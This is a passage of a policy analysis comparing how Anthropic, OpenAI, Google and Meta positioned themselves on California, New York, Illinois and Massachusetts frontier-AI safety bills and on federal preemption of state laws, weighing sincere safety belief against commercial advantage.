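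Amodei's letter gave Newsom the bill's pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision", but never asked him to sign it. It then set out principles for regulating AI "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Unlike the July letter, it has no position in its heading. Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if all of its changes were made, so it was keeping to its terms by not endorsing it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted Anthropic as a cautious supporter, and the letter's text supports little more than that.

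The letter's timing makes it more significant than its wording suggests. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had just urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Anthropic had already won its most valuable concessions, yet it still told Newsom, when only he could stop the bill, that it was probably worth having. That is hard to explain if Anthropic only wanted to avoid the cost of the law, since it could have asked for a veto too or said nothing. The letter is consistent with believing in the bill and also with wanting to look responsible, although a plain endorsement would have been better publicity.

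### Self-interest and the case against pre-harm enforcement

Safety advocates complained that Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill. Nidumolu wrote in a Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, that Wiener had revised the bill based partly on Anthropic's input. Zeff (2024) wrote in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that the changes gave the state government less power over the labs. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and told Zeff that they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

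The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the attorney general could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophe. The final text contains no such limit, and Amodei complained in his letter to Newsom that the attorney general could seek one before a catastrophe. But the group was right that the state had lost leverage, because a developer that took too little care could no longer expect a fine unless its conduct had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

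Removing those fines lowered Anthropic's legal exposure. Its stated reason for the change was that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Anthropic's safety framework, the oldest in the industry, was less than a year old. Amodei and other leaders had spent months writing it, but the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that if state officials turned the practices of 2024 into binding standards, they might lock the industry into bad practices.

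A person who sincerely feared a catastrophe could accept that argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $20 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage could lose at most a fifth of that amount. Second, Anthropic said its approach should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline "at their own peril" to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, but a catastrophe would harm other people too.

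Some safety advocates also saw Anthropic's proposal to wait for harm before enforcing standards as in tension with its own timeline. In the August letter, Amodei wrote that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, which would make waiting seem reckless.

That letter is also the closest Anthropic came to answering its critics. Anthropic argued that the speed of AI made regulation urgent but fixed rules unreliable, so the law should adapt as the science did. Amodei wrote that publishing a protocol was not enough, because a company could publish a very weak one and face only public disapproval. Companies also needed "harder incentives", such as liability, insurance requirements or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes. He warned that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to regulate these risks, and blamed the bill's supporters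 for underrating that problem until very late. He thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, meaning from August 2026, so Anthropic's positions on the bills of 2026 are a test of whether he meant it.

Some of the smaller requests are more revealing than the argument over penalties because they depend less on scientific uncertainty. The pricing rules would have affected how Anthropic sold access to its models. The checks on cloud customers would have burdened cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic. Anthropic said that the pricing rules were unrelated to catastrophic risk and that the checks duplicated federal requirements. Both claims may well be true, but removing the rules also suited the company and its investors.

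The request on whistleblowers is the hardest to reconcile with belief. Anthropic's version of the bill would not have protected an employee who reported that a model was dangerous if the company had followed its own protocol, even a weak one. Other California law might not have helped, since it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains. Anthropic feared that the broader language would lead to leaks of its intellectual property and to complaints with little connection to catastrophes.

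There is less sign that Anthropic was trying to hurt competitors, since almost everything on its list would have helped all the labs. The fine-tuning threshold is a possible exception. If a developer published a model that cost $500 million and another company spent $30 million retraining it, the final bill could have made the second company responsible for the result. Anthropic's threshold for that model would have been $50 million, so the original developer would have kept more of the responsibility. This would have mattered more to Meta, which published its best models, than to Anthropic, which did not. But Anthropic presented the change as relief for smaller companies and noted that several parties could share the fault.

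The list of requests fits better with the idea that Anthropic wanted to forestall a harsher law. The state Senate had passed the bill 32–1, so by July some version of it looked likely to reach the governor, and a lab that expected a law had good reason to make it milder. That would explain the requests, but not the favorable letter Anthropic sent to Newsom after getting many of them.

### Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta

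OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. He said that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the few available specialists would spread that expertise too thin. Kwon also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. He wanted states to limit themselves to subjects such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and data centers.

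Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere might have done little to avoid the bill, which defined a developer by the model it trained and didn't mention where the company was based. Withholding a model from Californians might have worked better, but the company would have lost a very large market.

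Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was a little unfair, since Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to a state board. But he did not argue against the safety duties, and wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing and releasing frontier systems safely.

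Amodei agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. Wiener had no confidence that it would act at all. OpenAI's letter pointed to federal progress, but the measures Kwon listed were, as he described them, voluntary commitments, support for a federal AI safety institute, research resources and education. None would have penalized a lab for releasing a dangerous model. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law, so Amodei's forecast has held up better. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal regulation in 2024, but in practice its position meant having no binding law for the time being.

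Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. But its formal position was to oppose the bill unless it was amended, according to a committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The analysis listed Meta as having "concerns". Anthropic's position at that stage also depended on amendments, but Google started from opposition.

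Meta objected as a company that publishes its model weights. In a five-page letter in June, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his argument that the bill would make it harder for start-ups to compete, because many build on free models. Wiener answered, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing."

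Both statements were broadly correct, but they did not fully answer Meta. Under the June draft, a copy of a model that someone else had retrained with up to 3 × 10^25 operations still counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. Meta had little control over Llama once people had downloaded it, so complying would have cost Meta more than labs that kept their weights private, or would have required it to end its open releases. Meta therefore had a strong commercial reason to oppose the bill, whatever its executives thought about catastrophic risk.

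Meta's complaint about missing standards resembles Anthropic's argument. Sherman wrote that there were no benchmarks for the bill's safety tests, and Anthropic wrote that best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". Meta concluded that the bill was a mistake, but Anthropic concluded that the state should let companies choose their own methods and hold them liable for the results. The fact that the science was so new therefore explains what Anthropic wanted to change, but not why it was willing to support a bill at all.

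A head start on safety frameworks also cannot explain the whole split. Anthropic named itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer called Magic as companies that already had frameworks similar to those the bill required. If having a framework were enough to win a lab's support, OpenAI and Google should have been nearly as favorable as Anthropic. The head start better explains Meta's opposition, since Meta was not on the list.

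### Musk and the lab employees

Axios reported that Elon Musk also cautiously supported the bill. xAI was missing from Anthropic's list too, so there was no obvious sign that the bill would burden xAI less than its rivals. Musk's support is consistent with his years of warnings about the dangers of AI. It could also reflect a wish to see OpenAI under tighter control, and we can't tell from one statement about one bill which mattered more.

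Pressure also came from employees of the labs. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter calling for better protection for AI whistleblowers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of its analysis, including the employees' view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee recommended stronger whistleblower provisions that month, and these were added to Wiener's bill.

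Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI. He told The Markup that he had witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to raise issues.

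In September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. They were a small, self-selected minority of the labs' staff. But most of them could expect no competitive gain from the law, and those still at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly disagreeing with their employers. A lab might also see support for regulation as a way to recruit, since some of the people it wanted to hire cared enough about the issue to sign.

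### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, a month after the legislature passed it. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected to strict standards for low-risk uses and wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

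Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who believed California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. His demand for more evidence was closer to Meta's and Anthropic's complaints that the science was immature, though nothing in the message shows that either company's letter persuaded him.

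In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener protested that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He added that Newsom's office could have raised its objections while there was still time to amend the text. The two criticisms can be consistent, because a law can cover too few models and still be too strict with those it covers. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. His complaint about coverage was probably not decisive, because in 2025 he signed SB 53, which also leaves out small models and puts far lighter duties on the developers of large ones.

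## Endorsements of state laws, from SB 53 to Massachusetts

SB 53 required much less of frontier labs than SB 1047 would have, and later state bills have gradually required more. New York's law closely resembles California's. Illinois added yearly audits, and the Massachusetts Senate wants outside experts to test the models themselves. If Anthropic backed SB 53 only because it was easy to comply with, its support should have weakened as the bills became stricter.

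| Bill | What it demanded | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Endorsed it | Asked for exemptions, did not endorse it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025–26) | Much the same | Took no position at first, later welcomed it | Said it had worked with lawmakers to pass it |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Published safety plan, in return for protection from liability | Opposed it | Backed it, then disavowed the protection |
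| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | SB 53's main duties, plus a yearly outside audit | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (2026) | All of that, plus outside testing at least every 120 days | Backed it | Opposed it |

### What SB 53 cost Anthropic

Wiener based SB 53 on the recommendations of the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

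Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after a major round of amendments and four days before the legislature's deadline. It wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Amodei told KQED that being transparent about safety testing was "something that Anthropic actually already does". Anthropic was already doing what the bill's two largest duties required, but the bill also contained others.

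| Duty under SB 53 | Existing practice that Anthropic cited | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 | Penalties for not following it |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | System cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results | A legal duty to continue |
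| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | A new duty |
| Send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | None | A new duty |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on what the company is doing | None | A new duty |

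The new duties were mostly paperwork, and the amendments had already made them lighter. A developer has to report the theft of its model's weights, or a loss of control of a model, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It has to report a model deceiving it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, whose revenue is just over $500 million.

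SB 53 also met four of the five requests that California legislators had turned down a year earlier, out of fifteen Anthropic made on SB 1047. It allowed 15 days to report an incident, left contractors out of the whistleblower rules, required no identity checks on cloud customers, and excluded lawful federal activity and the open-ended category of "other grave harms" from its definition of catastrophe.

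The exception was the scope of whistleblower protection, which Anthropic had wanted a year earlier to limit to reports of broken or misrepresented protocols. SB 53 also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Anthropic accepted this broader protection and listed it among the bill's achievements. It is still narrower than SB 1047's, since it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents.

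In its endorsement, Anthropic suggested three ways to build on the bill. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. Wiener had just amended the bill in the opposite direction on the last point, removing the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. The suggestions carried little risk for Anthropic, because the legislature was unlikely to add major duties in the last four days of the session. Anthropic did not call for restoring the independent audits that Wiener had dropped.

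Anthropic's main argument for the bill was about competition. Without a law, it wrote, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. That is a good reason for a law if the programs reduce risk, but a company already paying for such programs would also say this if it wanted its rivals to pay too. Amodei told KQED that if Anthropic could do the testing while growing fast, "the other large companies in the space can do that as well".

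Amodei also praised the exemption for smaller companies, saying "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to keep newcomers out. By mentioning the risk of being accused, Amodei was also unusually frank about the company's concern for its reputation.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives because the law burdened the company so little. The endorsement still mattered somewhat politically. According to KQED, Anthropic was the first major AI company to back the bill, large business and tech groups still opposed it, and the governor had vetoed its predecessor.

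### Why the other labs held back

On August 12, 2025, OpenAI published a letter to Newsom from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. Lehane asked California to treat a lab as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed both, so his proposal would have left California with little to enforce against the company.

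California moved some way toward that proposal without adopting it. The September text allowed the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that met certain conditions, so that federal standards could substitute for the state's own. KQED's article links to a Politico story about the amendments whose headline mentions "apparent input from OpenAI, others". If OpenAI did have input, it helped soften the bill without endorsing it. Anthropic publicly supported the bill once the softer text was published.

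The committee's summary of the bill's supporters and opponents does not list Google or Meta by name. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and three others opposed it unless amended. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

As with SB 1047, a head start on safety frameworks does not explain why only Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, so SB 53 should have been easy for them to comply with too.

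Google and OpenAI may have been more worried about what would come after SB 53. Even a law that places little burden on companies can establish that states may regulate frontier models, and legislators elsewhere can then copy it and add to it, as they did within a year. A company that expected this could reasonably oppose a law that placed almost no burden on it. Anthropic presumably saw the same possibility and either minded it less or wanted it.

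### Compliance since January 2026

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also explains how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the document evolved from what it had done for years.

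The new document is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic said would remain its voluntary safety policy. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic could therefore weaken a promise made only in the voluntary policy without breaching that duty, as long as it did not mislead the public about the change.

This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for the law, that it would stop labs from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. It does so only for commitments that a company chooses to put in its compliance framework. Companies have a sensible reason to keep two documents, since a company that risks a penalty for every ambitious promise will make fewer of them. But having two also makes the law even easier to obey.

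Outsiders can see whether a lab has published a framework, but most other evidence of compliance is not public. California exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has until January 1, 2027 to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents, and the attorney general has the same deadline for whistleblower reports. As of early December 2026, it is therefore too soon to judge from official figures whether Anthropic has obeyed the law better than its rivals.

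### New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic was slower to support New York's bill. After the legislature passed the first version in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had not taken an official position. He worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

The final version was closer to California's law. Legislators had dropped outside audits because of industry opposition, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* (Transformer). Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed Governor Hochul's December 2025 deal with legislators. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI later cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties.

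OpenAI's account makes its record in California look better than it was, since it had not endorsed SB 53. But it had a practical reason to like the New York law. The California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A lab that has prepared for one of these laws has done most of the work for the others. OpenAI has used the term "reverse federalism" for creating a national standard through matching state laws, without Congress.

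### Illinois and the liability shield

In Illinois, the two companies began 2026 on opposite sides. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes a liability shield as the bill's central provision. A frontier developer would not be liable if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly".

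Under the shield, if a lab carelessly released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon that killed a thousand people, the victims' families could hold the lab liable only if they proved that it had been reckless or had meant to cause the harm. Because the shield covered only the largest disasters, a careless lab could be liable for injuring 99 people but not for injuring 100. SB 1047 would have done nearly the reverse by imposing a special duty of care for the worst harms.

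Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness was not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Courts typically hold such companies liable whether or not they were at fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for what he saw as a very weak requirement. Munis also reported that the bill had no mechanism for enforcing the safety plans.

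OpenAI backed the bill in April. A spokesperson defended its approach as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

The shield would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, so Anthropic's opposition is hard to explain as an attempt to reduce its own legal costs. The opposition was also consistent with Anthropic's position in 2024, when it asked California to rely on liability after a disaster. The shield would have largely removed that liability.

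But opposing SB 3444 was also easy. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up protection that it would probably never have received. It also got favorable publicity that made OpenAI look worse. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was consistent, but weaker evidence that it would give up something valuable.

### Child safety in the rival Illinois bills

Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. According to Munis, the bill would require AI developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would create a system for reporting incidents. It would also make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

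Anthropic also supported a similar House bill, HB 4705. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that the bill would require large AI companies to maintain child protection plans for chatbots minors were likely to use, and to report safety incidents involving children to the attorney general.

These provisions fit the regulatory-advantage explanation better than anything in SB 53 does. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, while ChatGPT is a mass-market product, so the rules would probably have cost OpenAI much more. The rules also had little to do with the catastrophic risks that Anthropic usually cites when it calls for regulation. Anthropic's leaders may have thought the rules were good for children, or accepted the whole package for the sake of its provisions on catastrophic risk, but a company that wanted to raise OpenAI's costs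 would have supported the same bills.

Edly-Allen then dropped SB 3261 in favor of SB 315, which came out of private negotiations that included both companies. She told Moore that the change reflected "recommendations and red lines" identified in the talks, but didn't say whose they were. SB 315 left out the child protection rules but required a yearly outside audit. Anthropic supported it too, so it was willing to back a bill without the provisions most likely to hurt OpenAI.

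### OpenAI's reversal

In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped to align state rules with emerging national standards. OpenAI had stayed silent on the safe harbor, she wrote, and "some took it as an endorsement".

That explanation is not very convincing. The shield was the main part of the bill, and Transformer reported that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". People normally assume that a company testifying for a bill accepts its central provision unless the company says otherwise. OpenAI publicly disavowed the shield only after the bill had drawn outrage, including from Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who thought it might be the "worst state AI bill of all time".

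OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 was more substantial. The bill required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and to hire an outside auditor every year. Transformer believed this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. No state had yet enacted such a requirement for frontier labs, so OpenAI was accepting a new duty. A spokesperson promised that the company would do all it could to get the bill enacted.

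Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have changed its position because it had come to appreciate the stakes more, or because Lehane was "reading the room". The timing favors the second explanation, because OpenAI supported SB 315 only a month after supporting the shield. Its views on the danger of AI could have changed in that month, but the politics certainly had, since SB 3444 had become an embarrassment and more legislators were backing a bill that OpenAI had helped negotiate.

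OpenAI's desire for uniform rules explains more of its conduct than either of these. Niedermeyer gave it as the reason for supporting SB 3444. Moore reported that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, praised SB 315 for "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". OpenAI could therefore see both bills as steps toward one standard, although their consequences for the victims of a disaster would have been very different.

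SB 315 was also a concession for Anthropic, because it contained the same 72-hour incident-reporting deadline that the company had opposed in SB 1047.

The audits only check whether companies are complying with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls the bill "not particularly burdensome" and says the two companies' endorsements suggest they expected compliance to be manageable.

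Transformer reported that some tech trade groups still opposed the Illinois bill, including the American Innovators Network, which is linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported.

### Outside testing in Massachusetts

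The Massachusetts proposal is the most demanding of the group because it would let outsiders examine the models as well as the company's paperwork. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require three kinds of document from a large developer.

First, the developer would publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would state how much risk remained after the developer's safeguards, with enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion. It would cover any model the company used only internally that was materially more capable than its released models. Second, an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer complied with most of the law's other duties, much as in Illinois. Third, at least one independent evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk at least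 once every 120 days.

The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted versions of its published documents. They could question the developer and would have to state whether they disagreed with its risk report. They would also consider how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that made catastrophes more likely or harder to guard against. Each evaluator would publish its own report within 30 days of giving it to the developer.

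A lab would face about three evaluations and one audit a year, compared with one audit in Illinois. The cost would matter little to a company of Anthropic's size, which in May was earning revenue at a rate of more than $47 billion a year, according to Transformer. Losing control over information could matter more, because a company can choose what to emphasize in its own system card but could not stop an evaluator from writing that its safeguards were inadequate.

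*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed the more frequent reviews and asked the state to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion."

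Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison fairly describes the difference in depth, but it doesn't show that the lighter inspection is enough, because an inspector can't learn much about whether an engine might explode by checking the brake lights.

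OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. The amendment gives this argument only limited support, because it sets the timing of evaluations by the calendar and by the publication of risk reports, and does not require a developer to finish an evaluation before releasing a model. Ryan noted that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. The evaluations could still delay a release indirectly if they occupied the staff preparing it, or if a company held a model back until it knew what the evaluator would write.

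OpenAI could have pressed harder on some practical problems. The attorney general would have a year to develop a plan for the new evaluation industry, including standards for evaluators' qualifications, so evaluations might begin before the standards existed. Evaluators could not be financially dependent on the lab they examined, but the lab could pay them at market rates unless the state arranged other funding. An evaluator with only one large client might struggle to meet the independence requirement. Unlike the European code, the amendment makes no exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

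Google also opposed the proposal. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with both companies. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes that article, dates OpenAI's letters to August 18 and 19. OpenAI sent them to the legislators negotiating the final bill and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

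The House passed its version 148 to 2 on July 8 without any frontier AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn. Three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30 and were still negotiating as of early December. On December 3, the House's chief budget writer, Aaron Michlewitz, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills under negotiation, though his Senate counterpart was optimistic. If they miss the January 5 deadline, supporters of the frontier AI provision must start again.

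Governor Maura Healey would also have to approve it. She left the AI safeguards out of her own economic development proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state. In September, she called for federal regulation of AI, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). She could hold that position and still either sign or reject a state law in the meantime.

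### Support as the demands rose

Anthropic continued to support state laws as the proposals became stricter. It endorsed a California bill after legislators had removed the audit requirement, then backed audits in Illinois, and later backed more frequent and deeper scrutiny in Massachusetts. In 2024, Amodei had suggested that more detailed rules might make sense in two or three years. Anthropic was supporting stronger rules by summer 2026, roughly on that schedule, so his suggestion was not simply a way to put off regulation.

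However, none of these bills tested Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047, which was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The laws in California and Illinois let companies choose most of their own practices. The Massachusetts bill would make those practices much easier to criticize, but it would not let the state block a model because an evaluator thought it was dangerous. Anthropic has accepted more disclosure and outside scrutiny, but these bills don't show whether it would support a state regulator that could enforce its own safety standard.

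The Massachusetts proposal weakens the simplest version of the regulatory-advantage explanation, in which Anthropic supports laws that require only what it already does. Regular evaluations by outsiders with a right to publish would have been a new obligation for the company. Anthropic might still expect to do better in them than its rivals, and favorable public reports would be excellent marketing. But a damaging report would especially hurt a company whose reputation depends on caution, so Anthropic's leaders must either have been confident of the results or have wanted the evaluations even if some went badly.

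OpenAI's position has also changed considerably. In 2024, it told California to leave catastrophic risks mostly to the federal government. By May 2026, it was supporting a state law with mandatory audits. Three months later, it offered that law as a reason for Massachusetts not to go further. The forestalling version of regulatory advantage would predict this, but a company would also act this way if it sincerely thought that audits were useful and frequent evaluations were not. OpenAI's earlier support for the liability shield makes the second explanation harder to accept, but does not rule it out.

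### Laws built on the companies' own frameworks

Some critics think that laws like SB 53 serve the industry even when the industry opposes them. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety techniques and evaluations to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Once a legislature bases a law on those standards, officials may stop asking whether the public needs something stronger. The companies have then influenced the law by defining what counts as safety, without having to defeat a bill.

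SB 53 fits this description, since it made the labs' own frameworks compulsory without setting a standard for them. It also stopped California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. OpenAI provided an even clearer case in Massachusetts when it resisted independent testing by citing the Illinois law, which concerned the company's own promises.

The usual defense is that nobody yet knows enough to write better standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic made much the same argument in 2024. The argument is more persuasive for starting with disclosure than for stopping there, because what companies disclose should eventually help officials write better rules.

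Whether a weak law displaces a stronger one also depends on whether the stronger one would otherwise have passed. In California, the stronger bill had already failed, so the alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all. Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate have since used SB 53 as a base for stricter rules.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". So far, events support him more than they support Yew and Judge. That could change if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with a disclosure rule, because states could no longer add to what California began.

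The objection therefore damages OpenAI's position more than Anthropic's. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and it helped promote the idea that the law should center on a company's own framework. But if it had supported SB 53 to prevent stronger oversight, it would have had strong reason to join OpenAI and Google in opposing the Massachusetts proposal.

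## Filings, trade groups and the proposed freeze on state laws

In 2025, while California legislators worked on SB 53, several large AI companies asked the federal government to override state laws like it, some directly and some through trade groups. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium that Congress then considered, but it belonged to TechNet, a trade group that had asked the White House for a moratorium.

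### Requests to the White House

In February 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, which would set federal priorities for AI. The comment period ended on March 15, according to NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments. The companies answered the same question within days of each other, before any bill contained a moratorium, so their comments are unusually easy to compare.

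OpenAI (2025) made preemption of state laws the first of its proposals, and Google also requested it in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (June 2025) quotes a similar request from Meta. Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules but did not explicitly ask Congress to override them. Microsoft and Anthropic (2025) did not mention preemption. TechNet (2025) replied on behalf of its members, which, according to Obsolete, included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic.

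| Sender | Request about state laws | Request for federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exempt participating companies from state rules on frontier model security | A "purely voluntary" partnership with the government |
| Google | Preempt state laws that affect frontier models | A national framework focused on national security |
| Meta | Preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | No export controls on open models |
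| Anthropic | None | Government testing of powerful models, stricter export controls on chips |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models | National standards and a voluntary partnership |

OpenAI proposed that companies could choose to share information with the government and help keep it informed about their models' risks. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. Most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of cooperation under President Biden (Fortune, 2025), so OpenAI was offering the government something it largely had already.

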